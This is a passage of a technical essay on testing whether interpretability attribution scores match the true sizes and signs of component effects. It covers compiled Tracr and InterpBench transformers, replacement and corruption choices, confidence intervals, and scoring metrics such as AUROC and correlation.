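XAI-Bench can compute the expectation in two ways, and the choice can determine whether an input has any contribution. Suppose the model is $f = x_2$, which ignores $x_1$. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and $x_1$ is 1. If $x_2$ varies as it does in the data when $x_1$ is 1, knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5, and $x_1$ receives a Shapley value of 0.25. If $x_2$ varies independently of $x_1$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0. Liu and colleagues recommend the independent version for explaining what a model does, so it is the right one for checking attribution scores.

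They measure agreement with the reference Shapley values by Pearson correlation. With correlated inputs, the correlation was 0.810 for SHAP and 0.930 for SHAPR, a variant designed for such inputs. These figures would also be the same if every score were ten times too large, but the library supplies the reference values, so a tester can compute the errors directly.

### Transformers compiled from programs

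XAI-Bench and the additive formulas test scores for a function's inputs. To check scores for attention heads and MLPs, a tester needs a transformer in which the role of each is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces the weights of such a transformer from a short program written in RASP, a language for the computations a transformer can do. A RASP variable holds one value for each token position. Tracr compiles an elementwise operation, which computes a new value at each position from the values already there, into an MLP. It compiles a select-aggregate operation, which chooses positions and averages a variable over them, into an attention head.

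The compiler traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed MLPs and attention heads, and assigns these components to layers. Then it builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others. Each operation reads the variables it needs and writes its result to its own subspace, so patching an operation's output directly changes only one variable.

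One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one holds a variable that is 1 wherever the token is "x", and one holds the answer. An MLP computes the indicator and a head then averages it over the positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx", the answer at the last position is 2/4, or 0.5. If the corrupted input is "xaca", the answer there is 0.25. The reference effects follow from the program:

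- Corrupting the MLP's output lowers the answer from 0.5 to 0.25, an effect of 0.25.
- Corrupting the head's output does the same, so its effect is also 0.25.
- The model's other attention layer and other MLP do nothing, so their effects are 0.

Noising and denoising agree for every component, but the effects add up to 0.5, twice the total effect, because the head only passes on what the MLP computed. A tester who expected the effects to add up to the total would reject correct measurements.

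Attribution patching is exact in this example. The head gives each of the four positions a weight of ¼ and the indicator changes by 1, so the estimate is 0.25.

Programs can also supply the negative reference effects needed to test signs. Another program returns the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets. On "(()(" the answer at the end is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the corrupted input replaces the closing bracket with a letter, corrupting the head that counts closing brackets raises the answer to 0.75, so that head's effect is −0.25.

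Programs with numerical outputs are the best choice for such checks. Gupta and colleagues point out that when the output is one of several labels, Tracr only sets the weights to produce the right label. The logits still have exact values, which can be computed from the weights, but their scale comes from the compiler, not the program.

The separate subspaces also prevent most interaction effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Patching a component affects only the operations that read its variable, so interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that the corruption changes, for example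 when it compares two counts. On the 99 programs, a method that estimates denoising effects would therefore pass a check against noising effects. Distinguishing the two requires a program from the other 30.

Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that they have no layer normalisation, most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on them as "a minimum bar" for a method. Getting sizes wrong on the program that counts "x" tokens is strong evidence against a method, but a method that gets them right may still fail in a network with layer normalisation and overlapping variables.

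Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They penalized differences from the original model in every layer's output as well as in the final answer. They could reduce the "x" program from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. For a sorting program, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each position a token might move to, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. The program then no longer describes the network exactly, even though the network's answers are almost always right.

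### Networks trained to respond like a program

InterpBench deals with this problem by training on interventions as well as answers. Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer, with up to four heads per layer, to match a compiled model. They map each head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The remaining heads and MLPs should contribute nothing to the task.

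The training method is *strict interchange intervention training*. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Each training step uses one pair of inputs and three losses.

1. The *interchange loss* makes the same swap in the compiled model and in the matching part of the new model, and penalises any difference between their outputs.
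2. The *strictness loss* makes a swap in a part that matches nothing in the compiled model, and penalises any departure from the correct output for the base input.
3. The *behaviour loss* runs the new model without a swap and penalises wrong outputs.

The strictness loss extends an earlier method that used the other two losses. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute $3x + 2$ in one of its three nodes. Without the strictness loss, the network can answer correctly and respond correctly to every swap in that node even though the other two nodes supply part of the result.

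Training of the 16 main models continued until two measures reached 100 per cent on held-out inputs. The first, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps in matched parts after which the two models give the same output. The second, its strict version, is the share of swaps in unmatched parts that leave the output unchanged. Many of the 69 models that Gupta and colleagues added later fall slightly short of 100 per cent, and one scores 99.6 per cent on the strict measure.

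In a classification task, "the same output" means the same label. Suppose a swap should change the label from A to B, and the metric is the logit of A minus the logit of B. In one network, the swap takes the metric from +2 to −2, an effect of 4. In another, it takes the metric from +9 to −9, an effect of 18. Both score 100 per cent. In the second network, an unmatched head could lower the metric from 9 to 5 without changing the label, so it would also pass the strict measure, although its effect is as large as that of the true component in the first network. Training hardly discourages this, because with two labels the cross-entropy is about 0.0001 at a metric of 9 and only 0.007 at a metric of 5.

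InterpBench's labels are therefore much better evidence of which parts matter than of how much they matter. The training determines which output the model gives after a swap, but not how far the logits move. The logits may even contain interaction effects that the program doesn't have.

The regression tasks come closer to determining effect sizes because their loss is the squared error of a numerical output. But only two of the 16 main models do regression, and Gupta and colleagues use a coarse tolerance, counting an output as changed if it moves by 0.05 or more. If the clean and patched outputs can each be wrong by up to 0.05, an effect that should be 0.25 may come out anywhere between 0.15 and 0.35.

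### How well InterpBench passes its own checks

Gupta and colleagues validated the models with two measures. One is the *node effect* of a component, which is the share of swaps that change the output, so it doesn't measure the size of the change. For most tasks, it was 1.00 for every component in the circuit. It was never above 0.09 outside the circuit. In the model that just copies its input, however, at least one circuit component had a node effect that rounds to zero, so a correct score for it could also be zero.

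The second measure does register size. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the correct label for the base input. Then

$$\text{normalised KL} = \frac{D(\text{swap}) - D(\text{base})}{D(\text{source}) - D(\text{base})}$$

The measure is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if swapping the one component does as much damage as replacing the whole input. On five randomly chosen classification tasks, it clearly separated the components inside the circuit from those outside. However, the values varied more than those of the compiled models and did not match them. Gupta and colleagues attribute the variation to training for accuracy instead of for the expected distribution over labels, which leaves the same freedom in the logits described above.

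They then replaced the swapped-in activation with the component's average over the dataset, and with zero. The table gives results for five of the main models. The first three numeric columns show the largest node effect of any component outside the circuit. The last column shows the model's accuracy when all the components outside the circuit are set to their average values at once.

| Task | Swap | Average | Zero | Accuracy with all outside components averaged |
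|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens (regression) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Opening minus closing brackets (regression) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Copy the input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Detect spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Classify emojis by sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Single components outside the circuit pass almost as well with averages as with swaps, but many fail with zeros. In the bracket model, half of them changed the output at least 75 per cent of the time when zeroed. In the spam model, zeroing the circuit's own components had no effect, while zeroing a component outside it changed one output in ten.

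Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that the circuits are not entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strictness loss suggests a more specific reason for the failure. A component that outputs the same vector on every input passes any swap, because the swap changes nothing. The rest of the network can come to depend on that vector, which is lost when the component is zeroed. Zero ablation therefore cannot supply reference effects for these models, but its failure does not show that the labels are wrong for matched inputs.

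The last column is more worrying for measuring effect sizes. In the "x" model, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value moved about 70 per cent of outputs by 0.1 to 0.5, on a scale where correct answers lie between 0 and 1. Training swapped only one unmatched part at a time, so it could not detect shifts that appear only when several parts change together. For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the unmatched parts at once, which also makes backup behaviour less likely.

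InterpBench may also be harder for gradient-based methods than an ordinary network is. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients, possibly because training continued to 100 per cent accuracy, and suggest this as a reason why EAP did poorly there. The metric may be part of the cause, since they ran EAP on the cross-entropy loss in classification tasks. The gradient of that loss with respect to the right answer's logit is the predicted probability minus 1, so it is only −0.001 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999. A logit difference avoids this factor, so a tester should check gradients on both metrics before attributing the small gradients to the network.

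The labels also cover only whole heads and MLPs. Training never swapped a head's query, key or value separately, so a head may implement its step through any of them, and the program gives no reference effect for each one separately. In the benchmark's IOI model, each step of the mechanism corresponds to an entire layer. Its simplified circuit has only duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover steps, with no counterpart to the Negative Name Movers and backups that complicate the signs and sizes of effects in GPT-2 small.

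### Circuits that people worked out by hand

The original IOI circuit has those complications, but nobody designed it, so its use as ground truth depends on how good the analysis was. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Their main reason is that Wang and colleagues removed groups of heads together, which revealed backup heads that single patches miss.

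Lindner and colleagues warn that even carefully analysed circuits can be incomplete or inaccurate. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, write that such circuits may also include edges that correlate with the behaviour without causing it. Which components count as part of a circuit can also depend on a cut-off. For example, Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads using a 2 per cent threshold that they described as arbitrary.

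Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI examples. Swapping a head or MLP in the circuit changed the output 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for those outside it, and some outside had larger effects than some inside. These figures leave out the first layer's MLP, where a swap changed the output 99.9 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues did not study this MLP, and the version of the circuit that others use as ground truth does not include it. A method that correctly gives it a large score is therefore marked wrong when compared with that version.

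The circuit is even less useful as a reference for size. O'Neill and Bui kept its 26 heads and replaced the other 118 with activations from corrupted prompts. The logit difference rose from 3.55 to 4.11, so the joint effect of the 118 heads was −0.56. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a joint effect of +1.44 for the same heads. The corrupted prompts probably account for much of the discrepancy. O'Neill and Bui's fully corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.55, as expected if the two names were swapped, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three new names. Both measurements are legitimate, and the published circuit gives no reason to prefer either.

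A hand-analysed circuit gives a tester a description of what each head does and sometimes the expected sign of its direct effect on the output, but not the expected size.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to report how far attribution scores are from the true sizes on Tracr or InterpBench models. Published results on these models give AUROC or similar measures of structure. The studies that compare sizes use ordinary networks. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the relative error of attribution patching in five families of language models, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* also evaluates its corrections on transformer language models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, estimates and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 in one of the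 two robot-control models. In the other, attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. These comparisons measure approximation error, so they don't show whether the exact effects match what a known mechanism contributes.

InterpBench's IOI model has 24 heads and 6 MLPs, so measuring every noising effect exactly takes only 30 patched runs for each pair of inputs. The compute required therefore doesn't explain the gap.

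### Auditing a test model

A model needs more than "in the circuit" labels to be suitable for checking effect sizes. Before running any attribution method, a tester can audit the model as follows.

1. **Derive expected effects from the program.** Do this for a few dozen pairs of inputs, as in the "xacx" example. If the program implies only a label, write down the sign and leave the size blank.
2. **Patch every component exactly, in both directions.** Record the change in the metric, not just whether the label changed. If a circuit component has no effect on any pair, either the corrupted inputs do not exercise it or the label is wrong.
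3. **Check that effects outside the circuit are near zero.** Compare the largest of them with the smallest effect the test is meant to measure. A tenth of that effect is a reasonable limit if the aim is to detect errors of a factor of two. Then patch all the outside components together, since the "x" model passes the single check far better than the joint one.
4. **Repeat with several replacement values.** Use a second corrupted input, the average and zero. Disagreement limits which replacements the reference effects can use, and even in a compiled model an edge may matter under one replacement and not under another.
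5. **Measure the interaction effects and count the negative effects.** If every interaction is zero, the test cannot distinguish noising from denoising. If every effect is positive, it cannot test signs.
6. **Record the size of the gradient at each component.** Compare it with an ordinary network trained on the same task. Very small gradients help to explain a failure later, but they are not grounds for dropping the model, because a tester who keeps only models with well-behaved gradients has selected the ones on which attribution patching does well.

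If a model fails the third check, its program can no longer be relied on for expected values, but the model is still useful for measuring approximation error, with exact patching as the reference.

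## Measuring the reference effects

Exact patching has no approximation error, but each choice the tester makes can change the size of a reference effect, and most can change its sign.

### What replaces the activation

A transformer component has no "off" value, so a tester who removes one has to replace its activation with something else. The usual replacements are a vector of zeros, the component's mean activation over a set of prompts, and its activation on another prompt, which researchers call *resampling*. Activation patching is resampling from the matched corrupted prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

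*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over prompts and the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resampling keeps the average and replaces the varying part with that from another input. So only zero ablation detects the effect of removing a constant output that the rest of the network needs, as may have happened in the InterpBench models.

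*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a clean example of an edge whose effect depends on the type of ablation. The example uses X-Proportion, a Tracr program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. The model's one working attention head, head 1.0, uses only the token positions from the input embedding, which it needs to average over the right tokens. Each position has the same encoding whatever token is there, so resampling the edge from the input to head 1.0 replaces the positions with identical ones, and the edge's effect is exactly 0. Zeroing the edge erases the positions, so under zero ablation the edge belongs to the circuit.

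Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, although the three discovery methods they tested all used or approximated resampling. They therefore treated a correct score of 0 for the edge as an error. Miller and colleagues ran edge-level versions of the three methods and scored them against the circuits with and without the edge. None fully recovered the circuit with the edge, but all three perfectly recovered the one without it.

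The replacement also changes the sizes of effects that nobody disputes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. For a neuron with midpoint $m$ between its clean and corrupted activations, and difference $\Delta$ (corrupted minus clean), a replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

In the task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. The metric is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and each unit of activation raises the logit of "True" over "False" by 1. The clean activation is then at +1, the midpoint at 0 and the corrupted activation at −1.

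| Replacement | Dose and effect, true statement | Dose and effect, false statement | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the paired statement | −1, effect 2 | −1, effect 2 | 2 |
| Mean (2) | 0, effect 1 | 0, effect 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −2, effect 3 | +2, effect −1 | 1 |

Replacing the activation with its mean gives half the effect of resampling it, and both measurements are correct. Setting the activation to zero overshoots the corrupted value on true statements. On false statements, it moves the activation from its clean value away from the corrupted value, so a helpful neuron appears harmful.

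In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 downstream neurons and other directions changed their contributions roughly in proportion to the dose given to an upstream neuron, for doses between +1 and −1. Past −1, the response levelled off. Converting a result from one replacement value to another is therefore risky outside that range, and a replacement value of zero may fall outside it.

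Resampling has its own side effect of adding evidence for a different answer. Miller and colleagues tested this on a model that names which of three sports an athlete plays. With every component set to its mean, accuracy was about 33 per cent, as expected from guessing. With every component resampled from an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0 per cent. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's predictions stayed the same in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and 3 per cent with resampling. The difference is partly because zeros also delete the components that oppose the answer.

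Different replacement methods can give the same top component but different effect sizes. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's MLP ranked first under swaps, zeros and means, but the size of the measured differences depended on the replacement. The choice of replacement can also change the rankings. When Gong and colleagues used single-head effects to look for the IOI backup heads, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means.

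The matched corrupted activation is the right replacement for checking attribution patching, because the estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between that activation and the clean one. A tester who prefers the mean or zero must use the same value in the estimate, or the comparison will count the difference between replacements as approximation error. Kramár and colleagues exclude mean and zero replacements from their definition of an effect because the network may never produce such activations.

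### How to corrupt the prompt and what to read

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other replaces the key tokens with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". They patched clean activations into corrupted runs.

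When groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL were restored at the last token of the subject, the peak effect on factual recall was two to five times higher if the input had been corrupted with noise rather than token replacement. The direction of the bias varies, since token replacement gave the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

On IOI, noise corruption gave the effect of head L0H10 the wrong sign. The head helps with the task by detecting the repeated name, but it appeared to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the correct name an average attention of 0.58. Token replacement kept this pattern but switched the two names, whereas noise made attention more even, at 0.26 for one name and 0.21 for the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads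 recovered all of the lost logit difference under token replacement (a ratio of 1.04), but only about half under noise (0.49).

The choice of token to corrupt matters too. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the Name Movers. When they changed the first mention and the other name instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

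Probability is a poor metric for negative effects because it cannot fall below 0. In the runs corrupted by token replacement, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. The Negative Name Mover L11H10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. When the corruption used three new names, the average probability fell to 0.0005 and neither Negative Name Mover was detected, though both were still detected with logit difference.

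Noising has the same problem when the probability is close to 1. If the clean run gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, corrupting a harmful component can raise it by only 0.01, so no effect can be lower than −0.01. This matters for known-mechanism models, which are often trained until they give the right answer a probability near 1. The logit difference has no such limits. It also cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally, which is why Zhang and Nanda recommend it.

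### Components, edges and positions

The effects of a component's edges may not add up to the effect of the component. For example, if a component sends a 1 to both inputs of an AND gate, corrupting the component to 0 lowers the output by 1. Corrupting either edge alone also lowers it by 1, so the edge effects add up to 2. Component effects can't replace edge effects either, because two components can both matter even when the edge between them carries no information relevant to the task.

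Groups of layers behave similarly. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several adjacent MLP layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices change one published figure. Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference when the test replaces each component's output with its mean, except at the positions where the circuit includes that component. Ablating edges instead of components gave substantially higher figures, with a median well over 100 per cent when the test also respected token positions, while ignoring positions gave lower figures. If a reference effect is for an edge at one position, the tester has to patch that edge at that position.

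Adding up an edge's scores over positions is a common shortcut, but it can hide an effect when positive and negative scores cancel. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, so its sum is 0 and it ranks last. To see how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by EAP scores, once adding absolute scores over positions and once adding signed scores. The two lists differed in 17.1 per cent of their top 1 per cent of edges, while lists made using the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9 per cent.

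Haklay and colleagues label spans of tokens by role in prompts of different lengths, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A tester can use the same labels to average exact effects over matching positions.

### Averages in which signs cancel

The same cancellation happens across prompts. If an edge's effect is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean effect is 0 and its mean absolute effect is 1. The mean correctly gives the edge's net contribution to average performance, but the edge matters on every prompt.

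Sometimes effects cancel because of how the tester built the input pairs. In the Tracr bracket program, the head that counts closing brackets had an effect of −0.25 when the corrupted input replaced a closing bracket with a letter. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs changes the effect to +0.25, so a tester who assigns the two roles at random will get a mean near 0 even though the head works perfectly. The tester can avoid this by fixing the direction of the change or by reporting the two directions separately.

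Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the cancellation, but it creates a mismatch if only the estimate or only the reference is computed this way. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, but their attribution patching score averages the absolute values of the estimates for individual prompts, to keep opposite signs from hiding a component. For the edge above, the defined contribution is therefore 0 and the score is 1, even if every individual estimate is exact. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, and averaging them turns small effects that vary around 0 into a positive number. The signed mean is a better reference, with the mean absolute effect reported next to it.

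*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* looked for unstable signs in scores from EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several points between the two inputs. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1 per cent of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI received both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5 per cent in a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. The proposed filter is a bootstrap. It draws $\tau$ new datasets from the original one with replacement, scores each edge on every dataset, and keeps an edge if the interval

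$$\mu_e \pm z \, \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a threshold. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over the $\tau$ datasets, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

This interval is too narrow for judging a sign. The standard deviation over bootstrap datasets already estimates the uncertainty of the mean, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ shrinks the interval as resamples are added, even with no new data. With the ten resamples used there, the interval is about three times too narrow. If the threshold is 0, an edge whose true mean is 0 would pass as having a stable sign more than half the time. Leaving out the division corrects this.

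On the validation data, the filter improved scores for all six combinations of model and task on a measure that rewards finding edges that help performance, but it worsened four of the six on a measure of how closely the circuit matches the full model. One plausible reason is that some edges with unstable signs have large effects that differ between prompts, and the circuit can't behave like the full model without them.

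When effects are expressed as ratios, the average also depends on whether you divide before or after averaging. Suppose removing a component lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2 on one prompt and from 0.1 to −0.4 on another. Dividing the average drop by the average clean value gives 61 per cent. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50 and 500 per cent, which average 275. In their IOI tests, Miller and colleagues found individual ratios in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the average depended on this order. Measuring reference effects in raw logit units avoids the problem.

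### How much exact effects vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the exact effect across inputs was close to half the mean, while the standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues describe the extra variation as noise that the approximation adds. But their plots also show that EAP scores generally have a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. The ratio of standard deviation to mean rises because the mean shrinks proportionally more. For instance, exact effects with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might become EAP scores with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Using more prompts would make the estimate of that 0.2 more precise, but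 it would still be one fifth of the exact mean.

Some of the variation between prompts comes from the order of the names. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit consistently kept more of the logit difference when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Averaging each template separately shows this kind of difference, which a single overall mean hides.

### Confidence sequences

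An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval assumes that the tester chose the number of prompts in advance. If the tester checks the interval as results come in and stops when it looks good, it will miss the true mean more than 5 per cent of the time. To address this, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses *confidence sequences*, which give an interval for each sample size, with a 95 per cent chance that all of the intervals contain the true mean.

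For scores between 0 and 1, an interval with an allowed error rate $\delta$ and a fixed number of prompts $n$ has the half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The simplest confidence sequence spreads the error rate over all sample sizes by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, which sums to $\delta$ over all $n$. At 2,000 prompts, this increases the half-width from 0.030 to 0.070 but allows the results to be checked at any time.

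A second construction uses betting. For each candidate value $m$ of the true mean, we start with a capital of 1. Before each new score $y$, we use the earlier scores to choose a bet $b$. After seeing $y$, we multiply the capital by $1 + b(y - m)$. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The interval contains every candidate whose capital is still below 20. When the scores vary little, wrong candidates drop out quickly. Asiaee measured how much of the clean behaviour returned after restoring 13 heads of the IOI circuit. The betting method needed 102 samples to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

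The guarantee covers only the average of the stated score over the stated prompts and interventions. Asiaee says explicitly that the guarantee doesn't show whether the metric captures the mechanism. A certified effect can still come from the wrong replacement value or the wrong estimand.

A more immediate problem for checking signs is that Asiaee's recovery score sets every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. If an edge has a recovery of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, its scores are 1 and 0, and the method certifies a mean of 0.5. We can keep the sign by choosing a bound $R$ that no effect exceeds in magnitude, using $(\text{effect} + R)/(2R)$ as the score, and converting the interval back at the end. The same edge then has a certified mean of 0. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, also reports ratios with their signs for this reason.

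Testing many components requires a correction, because some intervals will miss the true effect by chance. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of components. With the fixed-size formula above, keeping the same half-width takes about 2.3 times as many prompts for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small as for a single component, and about 3.8 times as many for 32,000 edges.

### How many prompts to use and what to report

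The number of prompts needed depends mainly on the ratio of an effect's standard deviation to its absolute mean. Estimating the mean to within 10 per cent takes about $(1.96 \times \text{ratio} / 0.1)^2$ prompts, using a normal approximation. The last column uses 256 prompts, the default number of evaluation examples in CircuitKIT's studies.

| Standard deviation ÷ absolute mean | Prompts for ±10 per cent | Prompts for the interval to just exclude 0 | Margin with 256 prompts |
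|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 100 | a handful | ±6 per cent |
| 1 | about 400 | a handful | ±12 per cent |
| 3 | about 3,500 | 35 | ±37 per cent |
| 10 | about 38,000 | 400 | ±122 per cent |

Doubling the numbers in the third column gives about an 80 per cent chance of determining the sign. A pilot run of 100 prompts is enough to estimate the ratio for most components, and 500 prompts is a sensible default for the main run. Components with much higher ratios need more prompts or a split by template. If the aim is only to detect errors of a factor of two, a margin of 20 per cent is enough, which cuts the prompt counts in the second column to a quarter.

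Sampling is often unnecessary for small models with known mechanisms. If inputs are four tokens long and each token is one of four letters, there are 256 possible inputs and 65,280 ordered pairs of different inputs, so a tester can run every pair and the mean has no sampling error. When prompts come from a few templates, the bootstrap should resample whole templates as well as prompts, or it will understate how much the effect might change with new wording. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples.

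The estimates and the exact effects should come from the same prompts. Any difference between them is then approximation error on those prompts rather than chance variation between samples.

Beside each mean effect, a report should give:

- the number of prompts and a 95 per cent interval, with any correction for multiple components
- the standard deviation across prompts
- the mean absolute effect and the share of prompts with a positive effect
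- the replacement value, the corrupted tokens, the metric, and the component or edge and positions patched
- separate means for each template or direction of change, if they differ

For the edge with effects of +1 and −1, a sample of 1,000 prompts might give a mean of 0.00 ± 0.06, a mean absolute effect of 1.00 and a positive effect on 50 per cent of prompts. Publishing the effect for each prompt as well lets other researchers average the effects differently without rerunning the model.

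## Scoring agreement in size and sign

A score summarizes in one number how closely a method's estimated effects match the exact effects of the same components. Every such score ignores some kinds of error, and a tester can see which ones in a network small enough to check by hand.

### A network with six inputs

Take a network with the output

$$y = 2a + b^2 + \frac{16c}{1+3c} + (5d - 4d^2)$$

and two more inputs, $e$ and $g$, that have no connection to it. Every input is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the metric is $y$ itself. Corrupting $c$ takes its term from 16/4 = 4 to 0, so its true effect is 4. The slope of that term is $16/(1+3c)^2$, which is 1 at the clean value. The input changes by 1, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 1. The term for $d$ is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, but its slope, $5 - 8d$, is −3 at the clean value.

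| Input | True effect | Estimate | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $c$ | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| $d$ | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| $e$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $g$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The terms add, so the choice of estimand makes no difference. The whole discrepancy is approximation error, which arises because three of the four terms are curved.

The absolute errors add up to 8. A method that gave every input a score of zero would have the same total error, because the true effects also add up to 8 in absolute value.

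### Scores that use only the order

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. All four connected inputs have higher absolute scores than both unconnected ones, so the AUROC is 1, the maximum. Yet $c$, which supplies half the output, has the lowest score of the four, and $d$, which has one of the two smallest effects, has the highest. The AUROC compares only connected inputs with unconnected ones, so mistakes within the connected group can't lower it.

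The AUROC depends on how the tester treats signs. Ranking by signed score puts $d$ below $e$ and $g$ and gives an AUROC of 0.75. If the method instead subtracts the clean value from the corrupted one, every sign flips and the AUROC becomes 0.25, although the estimates contain the same information.

Rank correlations compare the whole order of two lists of scores. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, and Kendall's is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Neither changes if the scores change but their order stays the same.

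Spearman's correlation for the six inputs is 0.5, with or without the signs, but much of that comes from the unconnected inputs. Among the four connected inputs, ranked by absolute score, it is −0.83. If the network had 96 unconnected inputs instead of two, the correlation of absolute scores over all 100 would be 0.999, even though the connected inputs would still be ranked in nearly the reverse of their true order. In a trained network, the irrelevant components have small, noisy effects instead of exact zeros, and differences in how they are ranked can lower the correlation. In both cases, components that hardly matter can dominate the correlation, so it is worth computing it separately for components with substantial effects.

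### Correlation, slope and error

The remaining scores use the numbers themselves. Let $t_i$ be the true effect of component $i$ and $s_i$ its estimate. Pearson's correlation and the slope of the best-fitting line for true effects given estimates have the same numerator:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}} \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

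For the six inputs the numerator is 4.33, which gives $r \approx 0.31$ and a slope of 0.25.

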